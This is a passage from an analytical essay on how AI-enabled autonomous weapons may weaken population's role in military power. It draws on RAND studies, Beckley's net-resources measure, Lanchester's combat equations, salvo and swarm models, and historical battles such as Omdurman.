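# How AI may weaken the link between population size and military power

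## Why has population counted in military power?

Military power is a state's capacity to win wars, or to get its way because other governments think it would win one. For about two centuries, population has been one of its main sources. A large population gives a government more young adults to recruit, more taxpayers to fund weapons, and more people to replace soldiers who are killed. Artificial intelligence (AI) now makes possible weapons that need few or no human operators, so a small state with good machines might one day do what used to require a large one. How far machines can make up for a small population depends on what population has done for armies.

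France and Germany are a clear example of how population shaped military power. *Demographic Power* (Webb, 2019) compares historical estimates that put France at 31.3 million people in 1820 and Germany at 24.9 million. By 1870, when the two went to war, Germany had caught up, with 39.2 million to France's 38.4 million. By 1913 it had 65.1 million and France 41.5 million. Gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) shifted similarly. German output was three quarters of French output in 1820, equal to it in 1870 and 64 percent larger in 1913. The average German in 1913 was only about 5 percent richer than the average French person, so Germany's larger output came almost entirely from its larger population. France, which had overrun much of Europe under Napoleon, could no longer face Germany alone.

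### From people to power

*Global Demographic Change and Its Implications for Military Power* (Libicki, Shatz and Taylor, 2011), a study for the US Air Force by the research institute RAND, links population to military power through three resources: manpower, money, and very talented people who can write software and make complicated systems work together. The number of people of working age, defined as 20 to 60, contributes to all three.

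Population adds to military power directly by supplying manpower. A government with more people of fighting age can recruit or conscript more soldiers, and in a war of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, it can replace its losses for longer. Manpower became especially important when railways let nineteenth-century governments move and feed armies of millions. Large numbers of soldiers can also partly make up for a lack of equipment. Beckley (2010) notes in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* that Russia sent many soldiers into battle without rifles in both world wars because it had many men and little capital. Fighting this way kills an appalling number of soldiers, and a small country doesn't have enough people to do it.

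A larger population also gives a government more output to tax. At the same output per head, a country with twice the people has twice the GDP to draw on. Only large economies can pay for great wars. The United States spent roughly $306 billion fighting the Axis powers between 1941 and 1945, about three times its national product in 1940.

Population also contributes to military power through talent, though less obviously. A military that runs on sensors, networks and code depends on a fairly small number of exceptional engineers. A larger population should contain more of them, but they help only if schools find them and they end up working on the right problems. The other routes also depend on how well a state uses its population. Recruitment policy and willingness to serve determine how many citizens become soldiers, and taxes, budgets and the competence of procurement offices determine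 how much income becomes weapons.

The mix of people, money and technical expertise that a military needs differs a lot by type of mission. In a nuclear standoff, states rely on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making it look likely to fail or not worth the losses. RAND considers population a minor factor there compared with determination. Control of the seas, the air and space takes mostly money and technical expertise, as does surveillance. Peacekeeping and similar operations need large numbers of people. Conventional war between armies takes all three resources, but by 2011 it had been shifting for fifty years away from manpower and toward money and, especially, software. Any change AI makes to the role of soldiers therefore comes on top of this older trend.

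### Theories of population and power

A.F.K. Organski, the political scientist behind power transition theory, made population one of the foundations of national power, along with productivity and political capacity (roughly, how well a government can draw on its people's resources). In this theory, the balance of power shifts mainly because some states grow faster than others, partly because of population growth. War is most likely when a rising state that is unhappy with the existing order nears the dominant state in strength. The dominant state then has a reason to strike early, and the challenger is tempted to attack too soon. Webb points out that scholars in this tradition mostly use national product as a proxy for all three foundations. This is convenient but leaves out political capacity, the hardest of the three to measure.

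Webb argues that if all states had the same technology, equally good government and unlimited resources, population size would determine a state's power and population growth would determine how that power changed. France and Germany come about as close to these conditions as any historical pair, while Russia and Japan in 1904 were far from them. Russia had 145 million people to Japan's 49 million and more than three times the GDP, yet it lost the war of 1904–05. Webb attributes this to the quality of the population. The Japanese averaged 2.5 years of schooling against 1.25 for Russians, and they sent more than twice as much mail per head. This explanation may be right, but it leaves out that Russia also had to fight at the far end of Siberia.

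John Mearsheimer, a realist scholar of international politics, distinguishes latent power from military power in his chapter *Wealth and Power* (2001). Latent power is the wealth and population from which a state could build armed force, and military power is the force it already has. He treats the balance of power, the distribution of military and economic strength among states, as largely a balance of armies, because he thinks wars between great powers are won mainly on the ground. He argues that great powers need big armies and that only populous countries can raise them, so Israel (6 million people at the time) and Sweden (8.9 million) could never become great powers like Russia, the United States and China. He adds that only a large population can produce great wealth.

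Mearsheimer measures latent power by wealth alone. He reasons that great wealth requires a large population, so a measure of wealth already accounts for population, whereas a large population does not guarantee great wealth. During the Cold War, China and India each had far more people than either superpower, but neither was a great power. National product can also be a misleading measure of latent power. Britain and Russia had similar national products between 1815 and 1914, yet Russia lost the Crimean War, the war with Japan and the First World War. Its output came from a huge peasantry that ate most of what it grew, which left little for the state to take. For the period from 1816 to 1960, Mearsheimer therefore uses iron and steel production and energy consumption, weighted equally, instead of national product.

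Latent power does not reliably predict who wins a war. Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812 with 449,000 men against 211,000 in the Russian front-line armies. By January 1813 he had 93,000 left, although the Russians had not won a single major battle. Weather, disease and the Russian strategy of retreat defeated him. Mearsheimer uses the case to argue that greater resources improve the odds of winning, most of all in long wars of attrition, but do not guarantee victory.

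### Gross and net measures

Studies of war usually measure national power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability. It averages a state's share of the world total for six quantities: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy consumption, and iron and steel production. The first three are counts of people, so half of the index measures size regardless of income.

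Michael Beckley objects that such measures count a country's gross resources without subtracting what its people cost. A poor country with a billion inhabitants may have a large economy, but it has to feed, house, police and govern those people before it can spend anything on competing with rivals abroad. In his 2018 article *The Power of Nations*, Beckley proposed measuring net resources instead, using GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a rough but easily calculated proxy.

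Two invented states show how much hangs on the choice.

| | Populous state | Rich state |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 million | 50 million |
| GDP per head | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| GDP | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| City dwellers | 350 million | 40 million |
| Soldiers | 1.2 million | 0.3 million |
| Military spending | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Energy use (oil equivalent) | 400 million tonnes | 200 million tonnes |
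| Steel output | 60 million tonnes | 40 million tonnes |
| Composite index, if these were the only two states | 74% | 26% |
| GDP × GDP per head (populous state = 1) | 1 | 20 |

The two states have equal GDP. The populous state is nearly three times as strong on the composite index, but the rich state is twenty times as strong on Beckley's measure. That measure is GDP times GDP per head, or N × y², where N is population and y is income per head. Doubling the population at the same income per head doubles the score, while doubling income per head at the same population quadruples it. If GDP stays fixed while the population grows, the score falls because the same output has to support more people.

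Population still counts on the net measure, but only when the people are productive. It is less clear that income should count twice, as it does when GDP is multiplied by income per head. That product is a stand-in for subtracting what people need to live on, and it exaggerates the gap when one country is very poor. Suppose each person in both states needs $1,500 a year for basics. Subtracting that directly leaves the populous state with $0.5 trillion and the rich one with about $1.9 trillion, a lead of roughly four to one, whereas the product gives twenty to one. It is easier to defend the product's ranking of the two states than the size of the gap. In 1850, by the figures in Beckley's earlier article, Britain's GDP was half of India's and its income per head four times as high, which puts Britain ahead by two to one on the net measure. That ranking fits the fact that Britain ruled India.

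### What the tests show

Beckley's 2010 study is the most detailed test of how income affects battlefield performance. It starts from a dataset of 381 battles fought since 1900, which the US Army commissioned and the scholars Stephen Biddle and Stephen Long later corrected. The outcome variable is the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Most of the explanatory variables are the attacker's share of the two sides' combined total, such as income per head, troops or years of schooling. The regression also includes culture, democracy, recent coups, and the density of tanks, aircraft and artillery.

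The regression with all variables included used the 223 battles that had complete data. Income per head was strongly significant, with a coefficient of −1.89 on the logarithm of the ratio (standard error 0.58). If that is a natural logarithm, an attacker three times as rich per head as the defender would suffer about 38 percent fewer casualties for each one it inflicted than an attacker with the same income as the defender. Schooling had seemed important before income was added, but was then no longer significant, which counts against Webb's reading of 1904. The attacker's share of the troops had no significant effect either.

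Numbers still matter despite that last result. The ratio measures how well each side fights soldier for soldier, and there is no reason having more soldiers should make each one better. A side can lose more soldiers than its enemy and still win because it has more of them. Beckley cites a Finnish saying that one Finn is worth ten Russians, but even then Finland would be outmatched if Russia had more than ten soldiers for every Finn. Population provides quantity and income provides quality, and victory depends on both, which is roughly what multiplying GDP by GDP per head is meant to capture.

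The study has weaknesses. When Beckley replaced income with steel production or energy use per head, the effect disappeared once he added the culture variables to the regression. The World Wars and the Arab–Israeli wars supply a disproportionate share of the battles, though a separate check on two-sided wars between 1898 and 1987 showed the same pattern. Income per head may also be a proxy for something narrower. *Why Energy Dependent States Lose Wars*, published by the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, covers more than 200 battles between 1970 and 2020 and reports that states living off oil and gas took heavier casualties than their opponents even when they were richer and spent more per soldier. The paper's explanation is that oil money makes domestic manufacturing uncompetitive. If that is right, the ability to make and repair things matters more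 than income itself, and income is a good guide to that ability except where it comes from extracting natural resources.

*The Power of Nations* studied whole contests rather than battles. Beckley examined long rivalries, including Britain and Japan against China, Germany against Russia, and the United States against the Soviet Union, then wars and disputes over two centuries. GDP times GDP per head matched the outcomes better than GDP or the composite index did. The Chinese cases matter most here because nineteenth-century China had an enormous population and economy but kept losing to much smaller countries. However, the measure fails for the Russo-Japanese War, which Japan won. By Webb's figures, Russians in 1904 were slightly richer per head than Japanese, so the measure rates Russia about three and a half times stronger, a slightly larger lead than GDP alone gives.

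Beckley himself described a more general problem in 2010. Governments that can see they will lose usually settle, so the wars that do happen are disproportionately those in which the weaker side has some compensating advantage, often greater resolve. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars. A list of wars therefore understates how well any measure of resources captures military power, and a modest advantage for one measure over another on such a list is only suggestive.

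In *Power*, a chapter of their book on the effects of population size, Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) find that more populous countries have more of the things that make up power. Larger countries have higher GDP, produce more iron and steel, and depend less on imports and aid. They have more military personnel, higher military spending, more naval tonnage, and more universities and patent applications. Gerring and Veenendaal conclude that the link between size and power is "beyond much doubt". That seems right for inputs. But these measures are gross totals, the kind of figure that made nineteenth-century China look formidable. The chapter shows that larger populations produce more soldiers, ships and patents, but not how much fighting value each of these adds.

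### Where the people will be

If population still contributes to military power through all three routes, its future distribution matters, and demographers can project that unusually far ahead because everyone who will be 25 in 2030 has already been born. In 2011 RAND projected that the working-age populations of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong would shrink by as much as 10 to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 to 40 percent by 2050. China's working-age population was then just under five times that of the United States, and it would be only a little over three times as large by 2050. India's would rise from just over three times the American figure to five times, passing China's by 2030. The American share of the world's working-age people would fall only slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3 percent.

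Differences in productivity growth shift relative power more than differences in population growth do, but not overwhelmingly more. RAND compared the two across the 37 most populous countries. Annual growth in income per head between 1980 and 2007 had a standard deviation across countries of 1.94 percentage points, compared with 1.29 for projected growth in working-age population between 2010 and 2030. Among rich countries, whose incomes per head have grown at similar rates, population accounts for most of the change in relative power.

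The United Nations has since lowered its population projections. In 2024 it projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and that the total in 2100 would be 700 million, or 6 percent, below its 2013 projection, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). China, which accounts for much of the revision, is projected to shrink from 1.4 billion people in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to the Associated Press' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). These totals cover all ages, so they are not direct replacements for RAND's numbers. Most of the difference also comes late in the century, because the great majority of people who will be between 20 and 60 in 2050 are already alive.

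RAND's least accurate assumption was about the United States, where it expected fertility to stay near replacement level, about 2.1 births per woman, and immigration to recover strongly. By 2024 the American fertility rate was about 1.6. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The United States is no longer an exception among rich countries. Several of these countries already struggle to find enough military recruits.

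### Which route the machines could close

Remotely operated and autonomous weapons differ in how many people they need. A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed machine that a person steers and fires over a communications link. It moves the soldier out of the line of fire but still takes up that soldier's time. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human decisions, so one person could in principle send out many of them. As AI improves, each machine needs fewer people, and a state gains less from having millions of potential recruits.

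That would narrow the manpower route but leave the other two open. A state would still need a large and productive economy to pay for the machines, and people to design them, adapt them and keep their software working. In the invented pair above, the populous state would lose the value of its only outright military lead, its four-to-one advantage in soldiers, and would have to compete on a surplus about a quarter the size of its rival's. A country that is both populous and productive would lose far less. RAND calculated in 2011 that if China reached Japanese levels of productivity by 2050, its economy would be twice the size of America's, and an advantage of that kind does not depend on how many infantry it can raise.

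## What do Lanchester's equations say about numbers and quality?

How much a shortage of soldiers hurts an army depends on how fast its fighting strength grows with its numbers. In 1916, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described two possible relationships. In some kinds of combat, strength grows with the square of numbers, so a force half the size of its enemy needs weapons four times as lethal to be its equal. In others, strength grows in proportion to numbers, so weapons twice as lethal are enough. Most arguments that cheap machines can beat expensive ones are based on the first relationship.

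### The square law

Suppose a Red force with R units fights a Green force with G units. Every unit can see the enemy, aims at one target, and moves on to another once it has destroyed the first. Lethality is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units, written r for Red and g for Green. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes the aimed-fire equations as

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

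Red loses units at a rate that depends on how many Green units are shooting and how lethal each one is. Red's own numbers don't appear in the first equation because a Green unit always has something to shoot at, so it kills as fast with 50 Red units in view as with 500.

To see who wins, divide the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dG/dR = rR / gG

Multiplying out gives gG dG = rR dR. Integrating both sides gives ½gG² = ½rR² plus a constant, and therefore

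rR² − gG² = constant

The left side keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, Red can never fall to zero, because the expression would then be negative. So Red wins if rR² is larger than gG² at the start. This is the square law, which says that a side's fighting strength is its lethality times the square of its numbers. Setting G to zero shows that the number of Red survivors is the square root of R² − (g/r)G², where R and G are the starting numbers.

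Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds a gun and also gives the enemy one more target, so each of the other units draws less fire. The same result follows if we define two forces as evenly matched when both lose the same percentage of their units per minute. Red's percentage loss rate is gG/R and Green's is rR/G, and these are equal exactly when gG² = rR².

MacKay gives an example in which Red has twice as many units and each Green unit is three times as lethal. Under the square law, Red's strength is 4 to Green's 3, so Red wins. But if Green can fight the Red force in two equal halves, one after the other, Green wins with about 58 percent of its units left. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight in turn divides its strength by N, so a force gets the full advantage of its numbers only if its units arrive together. In 1940, Royal Air Force commanders argued over whether fighters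 should take the time to assemble into "Big Wings" before meeting German formations.

*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) also describes a mathematical defect in the aimed-fire equations. If the calculation continues after one side reaches zero, the loser's numbers turn negative and the winner's start to grow, so the calculation has to stop at zero.

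### The linear law

The Dupuy Institute, an American organization that compiles data on historical battles, states the condition behind the square law plainly. Units on both sides must know where their opponents are and shift their fire after each kill. When they know only the general area, they fire into it and hope. A shot is then more likely to hit something if the area is full of targets, so each side's losses depend on both forces:

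dR/dt = −gRG

dG/dt = −rRG

Dividing the second by the first leaves dG/dR = r/g, so

rR − gG = constant

When both sides fire into an area instead of aiming at individual targets, Lanchester's linear law applies, and a force's strength is its lethality times its numbers. An extra unit adds a gun, but it also crowds the area, which makes the enemy's fire more effective and cancels the benefit of having more targets to share the fire.

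The standard modern example of Lanchester's linear law is artillery shelling a wood. Lanchester himself had ancient hand-to-hand combat in mind, where each soldier can fight only the opponent in front of him and any extra soldiers have to wait. MacKay points out that a force under unaimed fire can protect itself by spreading out, since covering twice the area halves the enemy's effectiveness. A tank commander would like to spread his tanks out and hide them at the edge of a wood, where they can aim at an enemy who has to fire back blind. Analysts use this case, in which only one side can aim, to model guerrilla war.

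### Three hundred aircraft against 950

The two laws can predict opposite winners for the same battle. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report published in January, examines how AI may change the contest between quantity and quality. In its example, recounted in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 very capable autonomous fighters face 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as each drone.

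Under the square law, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger has 950², or 902,500. The larger force wins with about 304 survivors, the square root of the difference. Under the linear law, the strengths are 9 × 300, or 2,700, and 950. The smaller force wins with about 194 still flying, which is the difference of 1,750 divided by 9.

ScienceBlog says that each expensive fighter shoots down nine aircraft for every one lost and that the swarm wins "every time", but these claims are inconsistent. Nine is the ratio of lethalities, meaning how quickly each aircraft kills. It equals the ratio of losses only under the linear law, where the 300 expensive fighters destroy 950 aircraft and lose 106. Under the square law, they destroy 646 and lose all 300, a ratio of little more than two to one, because each has more than three opponents shooting at it.

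The swarm's victory under the square law is also narrow, since 900 drones would only have drawn. Small changes to the fight reverse the result. If the 950 drones arrive in two equal waves, the 300 aircraft beat the first wave with 255 left and the second with 200 left.

Crowding can also help the smaller side. MacKay considers a small, very lethal force in a "target-rich environment", where it finds targets easily but its many opponents get in each other's way. He assumes that the larger side's kills depend only on how many enemies it has to attack, and that the smaller side kills more slowly as targets become scarce. With RAND's numbers, the 300 would be down to 150 by the time the 950 were down to about 229. If ordinary aimed fire then takes over, the 150 win with about 129 left.

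Decoys are an even cheaper way to strengthen a force. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength is its average lethality times the square of its total numbers, provided the enemy spreads its fire evenly. An unarmed decoy has no lethality but still absorbs shots. Adding 35 convincing decoys raises the strength of the 300 to 2,700 × 335, or 904,500, which is just enough to win.

| How the battle goes | Winner | Aircraft left |
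|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, everyone engaged at once (square law) | the 950 | 304 |
| Aimed fire, the 950 arrive in two waves | the 300 | 200 |
| Aimed fire, the 300 bring 100 decoys | the 300 | 122, plus 41 decoys |
| Aimed fire, the 950 crowd each other at first | the 300 | 129 |
| Unaimed fire (linear law) | the 300 | 194 |

Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for deception as well as mass. The decoy result shows that the two are closely connected. Decoys add to any force that uses them, though, and the 950 could use their own too.

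Advantages in quality have sometimes been very large. RAND estimates that in 1945 the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers cancels that lead. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about as much as any air force can achieve against a capable opponent, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one aircraft in one year. Lethality is also hard to infer from combat records, because losses depend on numbers as well. If the Me 262 was nine times as lethal but always faced three Mustangs, the square law predicts that Germany would shoot down three Mustangs for every jet it lost. An analyst who assumed the linear law would conclude from the same losses that the jet was only three times as lethal.

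### What quality costs

A government with a limited budget has to choose between quantity and quality. If each unit costs c, a budget of B buys B/c units. Under the square law, the combined strength of these units is lethality × B²/c², so a weapon that costs twice as much has to be four times as lethal to be worth buying. Under the linear law, it only has to be twice as lethal.

RAND estimates that an air force could buy 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie for the price of one J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter. To match them, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as lethal as one robot under the square law (4.7 squared), but only 4.7 times as lethal under the linear law. RAND supposes that the J-20 could be at most nine times as lethal. If it reaches that ceiling and the costs hold, the robots are the better purchase under the square law but not under the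 linear law.

In the past, the side that chose quantity usually had to spend more in total, because its aircraft weren't cheap enough. A threefold advantage in numbers saves money only if each aircraft costs less than a third as much. At RAND's ratio, 950 robotic aircraft would cost about as much as 202 crewed fighters, or roughly two thirds of the price of 300. Much of the saving comes from removing the pilot, since a robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and no one has to spend years learning to fly it. An air force could store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally.

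Cheap weapons used to be inaccurate, which kept them closer to the unaimed case. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Accuracy moves a weapon toward the square law, under which numbers matter most, so having both numbers and accuracy matters more than having either alone. But an accurate weapon still requires information about where its target is, and an enemy who hides well can force it back to searching an area.

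### How automation enters

Nothing in Lanchester's equations depends on whether a unit has a person inside it. People come in when a state has to put units in the field. The number it can field is the smaller of two limits:

units = the smaller of (people × machines per operator) and (budget ÷ cost per unit)

Machines per operator is the number of uncrewed systems a force can keep in action per service member, including support staff. If a drone needs a pilot, a navigator, a technician, a driver and two people to prepare munitions, the figure is one sixth. Crews of several people per drone are still normal in Ukraine. If software took over navigation, targeting and most of the launch work, one person might manage ten drones. Going from one sixth to ten multiplies the first limit by 60. Under the square law, 60 times as many machines would have 3,600 times the strength.

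Support staff belong in the figure because they make up a large part of any army. By MacKay's figures, the Allies in the Ardennes in 1944 had about 0.8 support soldiers for each one fighting, and the Germans about 0.5. A drone that flies itself frees few people if it needs three mechanics.

The second limit soon becomes the binding one. In the invented example described earlier, the populous state had 1.2 million soldiers and the rich state had 300,000, and each spent $50 billion on its military. Suppose each gives a tenth of its soldiers and a tenth of its budget to drone units, and a drone costs $25,000. Each can then afford 200,000 drones. If the drones on both sides are equally lethal, the balance changes as follows.

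| Drones per person | Populous state's drones | Rich state's drones | Populous state's advantage in numbers | In square-law strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 120,000 | 30,000 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| 5 | 200,000 | 150,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 200,000 | 200,000 | even | even |

Early automation doesn't help the smaller, richer state. While the number of people limits both fleets, doubling the number of drones per person doubles both, and the populous state keeps its whole advantage. The gap begins to close only when the populous state runs out of money for more drones, and it disappears once the rich state reaches the same limit. By then the populous state has 10 times its original fleet, far short of 60 times. Further automation adds no drones to either fleet, and the contest depends on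 budgets, factories and the quality of the drones.

Once a state can crew more machines than it can buy, its population matters only indirectly, through the tax base. Cheaper drones make this harder to achieve, because a state can buy more of them and each still needs part of an operator's time. At $2,500 per drone, both states in the example would again be short of people, even with ten drones per operator, and the four-to-one advantage would return. Automation therefore favors small states most if machines per operator rise faster than unit costs fall.

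Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (RAND, 2026) that large quantities of cheap, expendable uncrewed systems could let the United States deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. They add that the US military faces several obstacles to fielding these systems. The formula treats people and money as the only limits, but a military that cannot write contracts quickly or train units to use the machines won't reach either limit.

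### Do real battles follow the laws?

The case for quantity depends so much on the exponent that the evidence for it deserves a hard look. Most of the tests use the Second World War, because few other battles left good daily records of both sides' strength and losses. The usual method starts from a general form, proposed by Jerome Bracken, that contains both of Lanchester's models:

dR/dt = −gRᑫGᵖ

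dG/dt = −rRᵖGᑫ

The exponents p and q measure how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers and on its own numbers, respectively. A side's strength is its lethality times its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives the square law, and setting both to 1 gives the linear law. Researchers choose the p and q that best reproduce the daily losses.

The square law fits losses at Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943, poorly. Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The Effect of Battle Circumstances on Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battle of Kursk*, counted only the forces that actually fought each day. The linear law accounted for 62 percent of the variation in losses, the logarithmic law for 54 percent and the square law for 29 percent. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, so a bigger force loses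 more.

*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) reworked Bracken's earlier analysis of the German offensive of December 1944 to cover the entire campaign and include air sorties. Neither of Lanchester's laws fit the data, and the logarithmic law did best. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) combined troops, armored vehicles, tanks and artillery into a single weighted measure of strength. The laws fit the Ardennes data about equally well, but explained only about 30 percent of the variation.

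*Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) reports that older methods explain between 22 and 48 percent of the variation in tank losses at Kursk. It gets a perfect fit by estimating new lethality values for each day of the battle. A formula with that much freedom could fit any battle, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the law.

The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on historical data, eight of them by outsiders working independently. None established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. All nine used data that the Institute had compiled, so a flaw in how it counted forces could affect all of them. The square law's best-known success is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, but analysts have rarely tested the other laws on that battle.

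Beckley found that the attacker's share of the troops had no significant effect on the ratio of losses. Under the square law, a larger force should suffer fewer losses for each one it inflicts, because it has more guns firing and spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. The linear law predicts no such advantage, which fits Beckley's result. His regression isn't a clean test, though, because commanders who attack with small forces probably expect an easy fight.

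A wider survey of battles by D. S. Hartley, which MacKay cites, suggests p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, for an overall exponent of 0.7. Numbers would then count for less than even under the linear law. The choice of exponent greatly changes both of the examples above.

| Law | Exponent on numbers | Cheap aircraft needed to match 300 that are nine times as lethal | Gain in strength from 60 times the numbers |
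|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 900 | 3,600 times |
| Linear | 1 | 2,700 | 60 times |
| Hartley's estimate | 0.7 | about 6,900 | about 18 times |
| Logarithmic | 0 | numbers do not help | none |

MacKay finds the poor fits unsurprising. The square law describes a single fight in which everyone engages everyone, and nobody keeps careful daily records during one. Battles with good records tend to be strings of small engagements on different parts of a front, and each may follow its own rule. Force sizes also change slowly within one campaign, which makes it hard to tell an exponent of 1 from 2. MacKay concludes that models like Bracken's are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

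The Kursk and Ardennes data do not support the 3,600-fold gain, which is a best case, and they make victory for swarms such as RAND's 950 drones look much less certain. But a lower exponent also reduces the disadvantage of having few soldiers. Under the square law, a state outnumbered four to one needs weapons 16 times as lethal to match its opponent. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs weapons only 2.6 times as lethal. This helps small, rich countries somewhat, because better weapons depend more on engineers and money than on a large population.

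Machines may also fight more like Lanchester's ideal than the armies of 1943 did. Linked sensors can supply every weapon with the locations of targets and which of them are already out of action, which is the condition for the square law. Jamming, smoke and decoys work against this. According to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report, combining data from many sensors into one picture is a problem that can outgrow any amount of computing power, which is a reason to expect that hiding will still be possible. We can't tell from past battles how these effects will balance out.

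### Salvos and swarms

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire. Missiles and one-way attack drones arrive in volleys, and defenders try to shoot them down before they hit. Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer turned analyst, published a model for this in 1995. If side B fires a salvo at side A's ships, then

ships A loses = (missiles B fires − missiles A can stop) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship

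Side A loses nothing if the result is negative, and it cannot lose more ships than it has. The same formula with the roles swapped gives Side B's losses.

The subtraction produces a threshold that neither of Lanchester's laws has, and numbers matter a great deal near that threshold but little far from it. Suppose ten warships can each stop 12 missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A volley of 120 missiles does no damage. A volley of 130 gets ten missiles through and disables five ships, and a volley of 140 disables all ten.

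Numbers are also harder to offset with quality here. A fleet with half as many ships as its enemy faces twice as many missiles per ship and fires half as many at each enemy ship. To lose the same percentage of its ships as the enemy, each of its ships must fire twice as many missiles as each enemy ship, stop twice as many, and survive twice as many hits.

Recent models of drone combat add movement. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) models a swarm of attackers heading for a valuable target, such as a ship, while defending drones try to stop them. Each defender has limited acceleration, a firing rate and a weapon range, and its chance of destroying an attacker falls smoothly with distance. The model tracks each drone's probability of having survived so far, instead of counting whole drones. At each small time step, it reduces that probability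 according to which enemies are near and how likely they are to still be flying.

The model would reduce to the linear law if all the drones stayed the same distance apart. A defender in the model has a separate chance of hitting each attacker within range, and that chance does not fall as attackers are added. Its expected kills therefore rise with the number of targets, as with artillery fire into a crowded area. The value of numbers in a real swarm battle would depend partly on whether drones can engage several enemies at once. If each drone can engage only one at a time, the fight is closer to the square law.

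*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates two drone swarms that collide and wear each other down. Attracting forces hold each swarm together. The defenders fly toward the middle of the attacking swarm, while the attackers steer around them to reach their target. Each drone's chance of being destroyed depends on the fire it faces. In this model, the side with more drones benefits from its numbers only if its software brings enough of them within range at the same time. The Big Wings were supposed to solve the same problem.

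### A battle is not a war

All of these models describe a single fight with a fixed number of units on each side. In Lanchester's equations, both sides keep fighting until one has nothing left. Commanders retreat, surrender or refuse battle long before then, as the Russians did when they fell back before Napoleon in 1812. An older analysis by a researcher named Willard, summarized by the Dupuy Institute, found that the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won historical battles. The equations leave out terrain, supply, surprise, morale and what a government hopes to gain. Destroying an enemy's forces is also different from controlling its territory.

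Even if the models were exactly right about one battle, both sides in a long war would replace their losses, so the outcome would depend on how much each side spends to destroy the other's units. Suppose each of the 300 fighters in RAND's example costs 4.7 times as much as one of the 950 drones. Under the square law, the swarm loses 646 drones, worth about 137 fighters, and destroys all 300 fighters, more than twice the value of its own losses. Under the linear law, it loses all 950 drones, worth 202 fighters, and destroys only 106 fighters, so it would run out of money first if it kept fighting this way.

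Over months, the size of a fleet depends on how fast factories build machines and the enemy destroys them. The average number in action equals monthly output times the average life of a machine in months. If drones last a week in combat, keeping 10,000 in action requires building about 520,000 a year. The second limit in the automation formula then becomes a rate of production, and a large stockpile only delays this change.

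Crewed and uncrewed forces differ more in a war of attrition than in any single battle. When a crewed army loses a unit, it loses trained people, and the country can replace them only with people already old enough to serve. When an uncrewed force loses a machine, the operator is usually still alive and can launch another as soon as it arrives. Being able to keep replacing the dead is one of a populous state's oldest advantages in such wars, and it is worth less when the forces are uncrewed. It regains some of its value if the enemy can find and kill the operators, who are fewer than the soldiers they replace and take longer to train.

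## Did earlier weapons free armies from the need for numbers?

Governments were looking for ways to fight with fewer soldiers long before AI. Since the late nineteenth century, several weapons have let a smaller army beat or deter a larger one. Other inventions, above all the railway, made a large population more valuable in war. Most of the advantages lasted until the other side had the same equipment and knew how to use it.

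### Machine guns on one side, then on both

On 2 September 1898, a British-led army under General Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist state, which controlled most of Sudan, outside the city of Omdurman. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* puts Kitchener's force at 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops. They had 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxim machine guns, and ten steamers on the Nile carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. The Mahdists had about 50,000 men. Cartwright, in *Battle of Omdurman*, writes that most of them carried swords and spears, though thousands had older rifles and muskets.

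The Mahdists charged across an open plain at Omdurman. British infantry began firing volleys at 2,000 yards, and each man could fire 12 rounds a minute. Cartwright counts at least 11,000 Mahdist dead, 6,000 wounded and 5,000 prisoners. He gives 291 casualties for Kitchener's side, while EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives 48 dead and 434 wounded. Even on EBSCO's higher count, about 35 Mahdists were killed or wounded for each casualty on Kitchener's side.

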